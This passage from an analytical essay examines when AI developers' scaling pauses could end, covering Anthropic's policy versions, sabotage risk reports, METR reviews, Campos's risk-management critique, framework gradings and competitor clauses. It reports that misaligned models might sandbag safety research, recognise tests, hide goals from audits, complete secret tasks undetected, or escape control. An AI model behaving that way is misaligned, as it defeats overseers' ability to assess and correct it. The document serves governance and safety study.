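A research result can end the pause only if the people who decide declare it good enough, and they may badly want to. Anthropic hoped that commercial pressure would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems". But the pressure is to satisfy whoever decides, which leads to solving safety problems only if that person is hard to fool.

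Researchers can check some claims of this kind by training a model to have a hidden flaw, then asking a team that doesn't know the flaw to find it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* describes several such exercises. In one, investigators found the flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to be subtly misaligned. In another, an automated auditor found quirks in seven of ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 without human help. One of the three quirks it missed was quietly underperforming on research, which is one way a model might actually undermine safety work.

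Exercises like these could make it much harder for a company to fool itself. A criterion might require an outside team to plant the flaws and set a minimum success rate in advance. The main limitation is that all the models in Anthropic's exercises were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was assessing. The Haiku model was also the only one that colleagues had trained extensively to make its flaw hard to find.

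In its 2023 guesses about ASL-4, Anthropic thought external audits should support any claim to have met the standard. Version 3.4 of its policy leaves the final judgement to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer in most cases. Anthropic does commit to publishing an outside review if the public version of a report on its most capable class of models omits important information, but the reviewers can only disagree publicly and can't stop the company.

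### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "consistently found" work with frontier models essential for developing new ways to reduce AI risk. If that is right, a pause could slow the research that is supposed to end it. Researchers might be unable to study a form of deception that appears only in more capable models, and they would have to work without better AI assistants.

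Anthropic partly answered this objection in the same announcement. During a pause, it could still use the most powerful models from the previous safety level to develop safeguards for the next level. If its early-warning tests worked, it would also have a model close to the one it was worried about. It would lose access to such a model only if the tests failed and it had to lock away the weights of a model that was already too dangerous.

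Researchers also have plenty left to do with existing models. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it had not yet repeated all of its auditing exercises with its newest tools, or with flawed models based on its most capable ones. It could do both without training a larger model. Its researchers still couldn't fully describe the goals and reasoning of the models they had. Holden Karnofsky had made the same point about the models of 2023.

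However, the gap in those exercises is also evidence for Anthropic's view. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models would be the most likely to evade detection, so success with weaker models may not carry over. Whether researchers need frontier models probably depends on when the pause starts. A pause that starts just as a problem appears leaves them with a model in which they can study it. If it starts much earlier, they can improve their general methods but may have to guess what the problem will look like.

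In 2026 Anthropic made a different argument that a pause would harm research. It said that if one company paused while others went ahead, responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research". This argument depends on the paused company falling behind its competitors. If every developer paused, today's best models would remain the frontier, and nobody would lose access to it.

A misaligned model could deliberately do poor work on the safety research needed to end a pause. Anthropic lists this as one of the main ways such a model could cause harm. The model might write faulty code, report false data or pursue unpromising ideas, and each failure could look like an ordinary mistake. If a paused developer relied heavily on its suspect model to produce the safety case, the evidence that the model was honest would depend on the model being honest. Version 3.4 acknowledges this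 problem and calls for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments.

### If alignment takes decades

If alignment research takes decades or fails, the exit-condition argument implies that the pause would last decades or never end. Some people would welcome this, and METR had allowed for that possibility.

A company probably couldn't sustain a twenty-year pause on its own. Anthropic promised in 2023 to plan its finances for a pause, but those plans could hardly have covered one that long. The longer the research takes, the more likely it is that the board will change, money will run out or executives will persuade themselves that a weaker standard is enough.

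A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a research success and some other exit each have a constant chance of arriving at any moment, independently of each other. If the expected wait is R years for the research and E years for the other exit, the chance that research comes first is

(1/R) ÷ (1/R + 1/E) = E ÷ (R + E).

With R = 2 and E = 2, the chance that research ends the pause is 50%. With R = 20 and E = 2, it falls to about 9%. If a strict law then made the other exits much rarer, raising E to 40, the chance would rise to about 67%, even though the research was no easier. These numbers are invented, and real chances would change over time, but the model explains why pessimists about alignment have the most reason to care about who can change the rules.

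A developer's optimism is hard to interpret. A company that expects to solve alignment in two years can sincerely promise to pause until it does. If it is wrong about the timeline, it will have made a promise it would never have made with better information.

### The affirmative case and its successors

Anthropic came closest to formally requiring alignment evidence in versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, a threshold called AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

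In 2023 Anthropic linked the phrase "affirmative case" to enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation. The 2025 requirement was broader, because Anthropic could combine evidence about alignment with evidence about the model's abilities and about monitoring, without having to make any particular scientific advance. This was reasonable for a model at the level of a junior researcher, which is far less dangerous than the models Hubinger had in mind. But safety research was no longer clearly required to end a pause, since a company could make its case mainly by showing that the model was weak and closely monitored.

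Anthropic first tried this kind of document on Claude Opus 4, which it had found to be below the threshold. Anthropic (2025) published the result as a pilot, so no decision depended on it. Anthropic said it chose the name "risk report" because it was describing the existing level of risk and was not claiming to have reached a predetermined one. That was honest, but a pause needs a predetermined level, because a developer can't fail a report that only describes the risk.

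The threshold became more pressing in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that the company could no longer use them to rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. It admitted to being in a "gray zone". To avoid relying on such a subjective judgement, it wrote a report to the AI R&D-4 standard anyway and published it after the launch.

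The report concerns sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and supported this with four main claims:

- Its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals.
- Its alignment assessment had found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
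- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment.
- The model was too limited in secret reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm under monitoring.

Interpretability played a supporting role. Specialists spent several person-weeks examining the model, and Anthropic thought they would probably have noticed a dangerous goal that was active in many situations, but did not expect them to notice one that appeared only in situations they hadn't studied. It wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by examining the model alone, and compared this to neuroscientists' inability to rule out deception in people.

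The third and fourth claims depend on the model's weaknesses. In one test, researchers asked the model to complete a secret task while appearing to do only its assigned work. It succeeded undetected 18% of the time when it could reason at length and a monitor could read the reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly get caught eventually. Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave too rarely for evaluations to detect, but did not trust the results because it had drawn out so little of the model's ability.

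### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals, and thought the evidence did not strongly support it. Testers had seen some mildly misaligned behaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, so METR suspected there might be more. It also doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

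METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is reasonable for a model already in use, but it isn't available before release. Anthropic's own argument was similarly limited because it relied partly on experience with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, which resembled the new one and had shown no serious warning signs. Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of argument could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. Such arguments work best when successive models differ little, and METR thought that even the change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 might have been too large for strong assurance.

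Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of its policy, fared worse. It covered sabotage in much the same way, and also covered the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Under a strict exit condition, a finding like that from an independent judge would keep a pause in place, but here it was only advice.

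### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic said the "biggest challenge" in its alignment assessments was the possibility that a model can tell when it is being tested. In 2023 it had already written that an ASL-4 model might be able to undermine its own evaluation. For Opus 4.6 it made the tests more realistic and drew on real use of the model. It also used interpretability to suppress internal signals that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this technique. Anthropic thought these precautions were adequate for a model of that ability, but METR wanted a deeper investigation.

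Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If they would catch only 20%, because the model usually recognises the tests, a clean result lowers it to about 0.8%. In the second case, almost all the confidence that the model is safe comes from what people believed before they ran the tests.

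The problem seems to be getting worse. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at noticing when it was being tested. Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic assessed in April 2026, seemed to notice tests even more than Opus 4.6 did. Interpretability can help researchers detect this awareness, which is an achievement, but it is still far from providing the understanding Hubinger wanted as a final barrier.

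Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview again judged the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it saw an achievable path to significant improvement on the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview. It had reworded that statement after a reader objected, and explained that it did not necessarily see a path to fixing all future alignment failures.

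Redwood Research questioned how reliably Anthropic's assessment would have detected a Mythos Preview that consistently pursued misaligned goals. It also thought such assessments were not yet critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to stay calm about Mythos Preview, but not about a later model that seems more likely to cause one.

None of this refutes Hubinger's plan, since he expected developers to clear early models mainly by showing that they were not capable of takeover. But the policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 doesn't include his final barrier. Version 3.4 recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. The argument may at first rely heavily on what the systems cannot do, and later on some combination of monitoring, restrictions and evidence about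 their behaviour. Anthropic plans to use interpretability in its alignment assessments. It expects to meet the sabotage recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

In June, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly.

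## Whether the resumption criteria are too vague

A developer can publish a resumption criterion and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether it has met it. Critics of RSPs have complained about this since 2023, and their complaint covers four separate gaps:

- The safeguards are undefined. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to have ASL-4 containment measures in place before training an ASL-4 model, but admitted that it did not yet know what the right measures were. One forum critic objected that Anthropic could keep this promise with almost any measures it chose to write down.
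- The acceptable risk is undefined. For weapons, Anthropic planned to identify abilities that would raise the danger "past an unacceptable threshold", and did not say where the threshold was. Siméon Campos, who was then helping to write AI standards, made this his main objection to RSPs.
- The evidence is undefined. In its sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic wanted "sufficient progress" in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to support an affirmative case for safety. One critic wanted named tests with pass marks instead. Another feared that researchers could pass such tests without understanding the model.
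- The developer judges its own case. Anthropic could resume training after a warning if the test "is determined to be overly conservative". It did not say who would determine this, though its board had to approve the replacement test. In 2024 a critic complained that every company's policy left such decisions to the company's own leaders.

These gaps need different remedies. Anthropic listed its ASL-3 security measures in some detail, so an auditor could have checked for centralised storage of the weights or for signed software. But the auditor could not have checked whether those measures reduced the risk enough, because Anthropic had not said how much reduction would be enough. An independent judge would not have solved that problem, since the judge would have had to invent the standard.

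### Campos's comparison with other dangerous industries

Campos published his critique in October 2023, after several months of studying safety in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He compared METR's components of an RSP with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk. In his account of ordinary risk management, a company first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then looks systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until the estimates fall below those limits. Afterwards it watches for changes and reports to the people who bear the risk.

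Campos thought METR's ideas on accountability matched the standard fairly well, but that RSPs left out its first step, deciding how much risk to tolerate. METR and Anthropic started from dangerous capabilities, which he regarded as sources of risk, and did not state the level of risk they wanted to stay below. METR had suggested a threshold at which a model would let most people with a life sciences degree match a specialist at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10% of them. Nobody could answer without knowing how many deaths, at what probability, METR considered tolerable.

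Campos had a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show that the chance was below one in a thousand, and he found the higher figures alarming. If a company calls a disaster unlikely and it happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the company misjudged the risk or was unlucky.

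Companies had not fixed this two years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which Campos co-authored, assessed twelve companies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI had put numbers on severe harm, but had not said what chance of such harm it would accept. Anthropic's change in 2026 from "very low" to "low" misalignment risk has the same problem, because without numbers it could mean that the risk doubled or that it grew a hundredfold.

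Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. According to the figures Campos quoted, the American regulator requires that a reactor design's theoretical chance of core damage be no more than one in 10,000 per year. Utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best plants in operation achieve about one in a million. Engineers developed such estimates when they had seen very few accidents, so Campos did not accept that AI was too new for similar estimates.

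The comparison with nuclear power is limited. An engineer can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count, but nobody has comparable data on how often training gives a model a hidden aim. Campos himself said that people can limit a nuclear plant's risk largely because they understand the plant. He concluded that a developer that cannot show its risk is acceptable has failed. That argument is about who bears the burden of proof, because it would rule out many models whatever wording the developer used.

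He also made a more modest proposal, in which an independent body would choose AI experts, forecasters and risk management specialists to estimate the dangers of an ASL-3 model. They would estimate, for example, the annual chance that China, Russia or North Korea would steal it, and the chance that a stolen copy would help someone build a biological weapon. The group would publish its method and results. The estimates would still be opinions, but outsiders could compare them with the company's own view and argue about whether the total risk was acceptable.

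Campos informally asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system. Their answers were above 1%, and as high as 5%, assuming that people remained as bad at measuring capabilities as they were in 2023. Anthropic has offered models under ASL-3 since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but a record this short is only weak evidence against an estimate of 5% a year.

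A company that sets a limit on total risk also needs to search for dangers nobody has listed. Campos pointed to Chernobyl, an accident that engineers had not thought possible. RSPs started from a short list of feared abilities and had no process for extending it, and he thought they ignored how abilities might combine. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave every company they assessed between 0% and 10% for its plans to find new kinds of risk. Campos also thought that competitor clauses destroyed the commitments that contained them.

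He harshly criticized the name "responsible scaling", which he said implied that scaling would continue and that someone had established it could be responsible. If experts could not rule out a 1% chance of extinction, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name. He wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to state at the top both that they could not show the measures were sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as law.

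A supporter of RSPs later leaned towards agreeing about the name, as Christiano had, but doubted that it still mattered. Another participant wanted a distinct name because RSPs had features that most voluntary commitments lacked, such as different rules for models with different levels of danger. Campos approved of some of those features, including requirements that a company must meet before continuing, and thought METR's safety margins and technical tests would improve existing standards. He also admitted that many specialists considered the ISO standards weak. He argued that RSPs should have started from established risk management and added these details.

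One reader was frustrated that the critique spent so long showing that current RSPs were insufficient, which the reader already accepted. The reader thought the important question was whether early rules would make better rules easier to pass. This is a fair answer to the charge that RSPs are inadequate, but it doesn't address the charge that they are vaguely worded. A government that copies a vague policy into law gets a rule that is hard to enforce, even if it hopes to improve the rule later.

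### What the forum critics wanted

In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a critic used hypothetical tests to show how specific a good policy should be. A developer would promise to run five specific tests for ten specific abilities. If a model scored above 20 on a test for deception, the developer would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a stricter test. The developer would also name the methods it planned to use to fix the model and explain why it expected them to work. By comparison, Anthropic's plan for ASL-4 appeared to rely on trust in the company.

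The critic accepted that nobody could yet write such a policy, but was more worried that supporters were describing what an RSP could be when the only existing one was much weaker. Policymakers might then credit the existing RSP with strengths it lacked. A defender replied that Anthropic and METR were not reckless and that writing a good RSP was a hard open problem. The critic agreed, and thought supporters should therefore tell governments that no adequate policy existed. In its revision later that month, METR stated that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

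More specific tests would not have satisfied everyone. The commenter who compared AI safety with research on attention in neuroscience thought that demands for concrete proposals could keep growing, because each new measurement leads people to overestimate what anyone knows and ask for more. The commenter would have preferred Anthropic to say that it had no "nines" to offer, meaning that it could not be 99% or 99.9% sure its plan would prevent disaster.

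A company that adopted a pass mark for deception to satisfy the first critic could make the mistake the second critic feared. Precision helps when a test measures something close to the danger, as when a team tests security fairly directly by trying to steal a file. A deception score might only measure how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, so setting a pass mark could be worse than admitting ignorance.

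Another critic suggested deliberately extreme defaults. Where nobody knows the right condition for resuming, the developer would adopt one that is stricter than seems reasonable, and relax it only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for doing so. The developer could then commit to a condition in advance without pretending to understand the problem. But this might delay safe models for years, so a company with competitors would have little reason to agree.

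By 2024 several companies had responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and the debate turned to how they could change them. A supporter of RSPs said they should contain "red lines", including some at points where the developer did not yet know how to ensure safety. The developer would promise not to cross such a line until it had published new rules and given the public a chance to examine them. A critic answered that no existing policy met this standard. Anthropic came closest because it had promised to publish a new version before moving to ASL-4, but it had not promised to allow time for public review.

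The critic was right about Anthropic's text. The 2023 procedure required changes to appear in the policy before they took effect, but the company could resume training the same day it published them. A waiting period would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. California's law does not require a waiting period, since it lets a company publish a change after making it.

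The 2024 critic also complained that company leaders would decide when safeguards were good enough without promising to explain their reasoning. OpenAI's policy at the time seemed the best on this point, because its risk categories had written descriptions that outsiders could compare the decision with.

### The case for leaving a blank

Anthropic deliberately left the ASL-4 safeguards blank because it expected that definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Hubinger's worry that companies would game an early test was another reason to wait. Another defender compared the situation to moving through fog, where a company can only set rules for the stretch of road it can see.

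Anthropic's own tests support the view that early criteria go wrong. One of the five tasks in its 2023 autonomy test was to add an administration page to Flask, a common toolkit for building websites. This was a reasonable check of whether a model could work with other people's code, but routine programming is a poor test of whether a more advanced model is dangerous. A company that had to pause because its model passed a task like that would soon want to change the rule, and each change would make the next easier.

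Leaving ASL-4 undefined in 2023 was defensible, provided that Anthropic could not proceed without a definition. It had to define ASL-4 capabilities and tests before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it had not promised a strict definition, and its board could withdraw the requirement.

One reader, who thought the policy "fine for what it is", suggested that Anthropic could have published the best safety plan for ASL-4 that current science allowed and explained why it would not be enough. The company's list of ideas for ASL-4 partly did this. A fuller draft would have let outsiders see whether the final standard was stronger or weaker than the one Anthropic had already called insufficient.

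### Whether later versions filled the gaps

Defenders of the first RSPs expected later versions to be better, but Campos doubted it. He asked for an example of any industry that had substantially tightened its standards within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades, with crashes during that time.

Anthropic filled some of the gaps. In 2023 it had no written threshold for weapons, but by the time it assessed Opus 4 it had one clear enough to change how it released the model. It also met an ASL-3 deployment standard that many people had expected to be difficult. Critics who thought the company would never get beyond promises were wrong about these improvements.

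Anthropic never fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards. One defender had called that part of the policy an "IOU" and hoped that an independent body would be writing the standards by the time they were due. Anthropic cancelled the deadline for defining them in March 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of the policy and found no ASL-4 standard for either security or deployment. Anthropic still had not written one when it replaced the scheme in February 2026, by which time it argued that specifying safeguards so early had been too rigid. OpenAI had similarly left safeguards undefined at its Critical level.

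xAI went backwards. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific thresholds for capabilities, and its final version of August 2025 did not. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. There may have been good reasons to drop them, but an outsider who saw only the final version would not know that the company had ever proposed a line that its own model had crossed.

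The argument that later versions can fill a gap therefore depends on the rule for making later versions, because a company that can add a missing standard can also remove an inconvenient one. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a record, which is one reason its retreats are better documented than other companies'.

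### Turning "significant expense" into a test

Some vague criteria could be much more precise. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to ensure that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense". A critic suggested that the company name a sum of money and define success as surviving an attack by an independent group of experts. With invented figures, the criterion might read:

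> Training may resume when an assessor chosen by a government institute certifies that a state would have at most a 10% chance of stealing the weights in an attack costing $50 million. Before deciding, the assessor hires a security firm to spend six months and $5 million trying to copy a dummy file that has the same protection as the weights. The firm starts with the account of one ordinary employee. If the firm succeeds, the developer must fix the weakness and face a new attack before resuming training.

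The criterion needs to specify a probability of success as well as a sum of money, because a state can try more than once. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, a successful theft costs c ÷ p on average. An attack that costs $50 million and works one time in ten costs a state an average of $500 million per success. If it works half the time, the average falls to $100 million. Real attackers learn from their failures, which would lower these figures.

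If a criterion requires that stealing a model cost at least $500 million, someone still has to decide whether that is enough. A state that would otherwise spend $2 billion to train an equivalent model would save $1.5 billion by stealing one at that price. The right figure depends on what the model is worth to the thief and how much harm a stolen copy could do, so stating a figure makes the accepted level of risk clear but does not justify it.

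The attack by experts cannot prove the 10% figure either, because a system that thieves could beat half the time would survive a single attack half the time. If the true chance of success were 10%, n independent attacks would all fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 29. The assessor would therefore need 29 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the chance was below 10%. At $5 million and six months each, these attacks would cost $145 million and take more than fourteen years if the firm ran them one after another.

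A hired firm also works under limits that a state does not. It cannot threaten an employee's family, and it may not have a state's supply of undisclosed software flaws. Starting with an employee's account makes up for some of this, but nobody knows how many millions of dollars that advantage is worth. The assessor therefore has to use judgement to extrapolate from a $5 million exercise to a $50 million attack, and must study the system's design as well as the exercise's result.

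The assessor would also have to decide, for example, whether copying part of the file counts as theft and whether the firm tried hard enough. A developer that chose and paid its own assessor could look for a lenient one. In the worked criterion, a government institute chooses the assessor instead, so the institute needs staff who understand the subject and do not expect to work for the developer soon.

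The precise version would still be a large improvement, because the developer could fail it. Anthropic's 2023 list for ASL-3 required simulated break-ins and a permanent team of internal attackers, but it didn't specify what results they had to achieve. The list was stricter about deployment, where outside experts had to try to extract dangerous information and fail. Setting a similar requirement for security would not have required new science.

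The worked criterion would also be harder to weaken quietly. After Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, outsiders had to guess how many employees the standard no longer covered. To make the same change under the worked criterion, the company would have had to ask the assessor to start the attack from a less privileged account, which anyone could have understood.

### How outside graders have scored the frameworks

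Several groups have graded company policies. In an early exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Meta 48% and marked another company down for not yet having published a policy on scaling. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, where Campos also worked, graded the policy texts in the most detail.

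Researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. One researcher scored identification, analysis and treatment of risk, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results. The researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

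The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. They chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones. Safety frameworks were one of the areas. The two projects both graded these five developers of frontier models:

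| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis | SaferAI, governance | 2026 index, safety frameworks | 2026 index, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | D | F |

The scores use different scales, so Anthropic's 34% and its B- do not necessarily conflict. SaferAI compared companies with an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice, and acknowledged that low scores might be natural for a young field. It also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company withdrew its general promise to pause. The two rankings are similar, but they are not independent, because the index divides safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI.

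SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, mostly because SaferAI graded only the companies' written policies. Meta's policy described threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted other work, such as research and published test results. A company's policy can be firmer or vaguer than its other safety work would suggest.

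SaferAI's scores on individual criteria are more informative about resuming work than its totals. No company scored above 10% for stating a measurable standard that safeguards against misuse had to meet, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The highest score for promising to halt development until safeguards were sufficient was 50%, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all received. It is hard to see why xAI, which had written only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, scored as high as Anthropic, which had promised to pause training. The rubric left a lot of room for judgement even with 65 criteria.

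SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, which includes who decides and who checks them, against a median of 20%. It would score only 28% for risk analysis, which includes the acceptable level of risk and the evidence for meeting it. The 28% appears too low, since OpenAI alone scored that much and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 80 points higher than OpenAI on one of the criteria. The gap between the two areas is probably still real, because companies could stop judging their own cases by copying existing arrangements, but nobody has yet shown how to set and justify an acceptable level of risk from frontier AI.

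The graders have their own interests. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Its rubric follows a scheme that Campos helped to design, so companies were bound to lose marks for the omissions he had complained about in 2023. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Readers can discount the totals for these reasons, but they can check for themselves whether a company has stated a probability or a pass mark.

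Companies' scores improved slightly overall in the year after the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July. Out of a possible 4.3 points, Anthropic rose from 2.64 to 2.66 and OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28. The institute changed some of its indicators in between, so small differences mean little. The 2026 reviewers credited the leading companies with fuller frameworks, but thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

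The reviewers' recommendations concern gaps that critics had found in 2023. They wanted Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk, and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive publicly supported the option of an internationally coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps in their support, because none of them had defined what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

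## Continuing because competitors do not stop

A developer can end a pause without improving its safeguards if it decides that pausing does no good while its competitors continue. Several safety policies have a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards or continue development for this reason. Until 2026, these clauses were exceptions to a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic made the reasoning behind them central to its policy and withdrew its general promise to pause.

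### Competitor clauses from 2023 to 2025

METR noted in 2023 that RSPs could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not. It therefore suggested that a developer could keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried every other way of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Meanwhile, the developer would have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

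METR wanted the exception to be embarrassing to use, so the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to say clearly that AI systems, including its own, already posed catastrophic risks. METR did not require the developer to tell the public, so a company could have made this admission privately.

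Anthropic's clause of September 2023 was narrower and applied only to extreme emergencies. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as it could. An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards would hardly have qualified. Anthropic also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline when it measured how much danger its own model added, so it could not use a rival's dangerous release to justify one of its own.

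In a footnote to version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if even one other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

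OpenAI's April 2025 provision applies once another frontier developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The provision is stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which covered a rival that was only approaching a threshold. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

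### Marginal and absolute risk

The later clauses let a developer judge itself by marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the danger from its own systems, regardless of what other developers do. How much the two differ depends on the kind of harm.

If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second model that gives the same help adds little risk, even though its absolute risk is high. The argument from marginal risk is therefore fairly strong for this kind of misuse.

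The argument for continuing because competitors do not stop is much weaker when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. Suppose that five developers each run a model with an independent 2% chance a year of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 7.8%, which removes nearly all of the 2% that developer was responsible for, even though the other four continue. These figures are invented, and a real pause might change how the other four behave, but a rival's dangerous model does not make a developer's own model less likely to escape.

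All five developers could also point to the others and call their own contribution modest, and the total would stay at 9.6%. Anthropic's 2023 rule against counting rivals' models was meant to prevent this kind of reasoning.

### What replaced the general promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy began with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

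The recommendations no longer list required safeguards for each level. Anthropic asks every frontier developer to make a strong argument that it has contained the relevant risk:

| Capability or use | What the developer should argue | What Anthropic expects of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights | To meet the recommendation continuously, without a guarantee |
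| Helping attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | The same for much stronger attackers | To extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments; it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation |
| Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets | The systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely | To meet the recommendation continually, without a guarantee |
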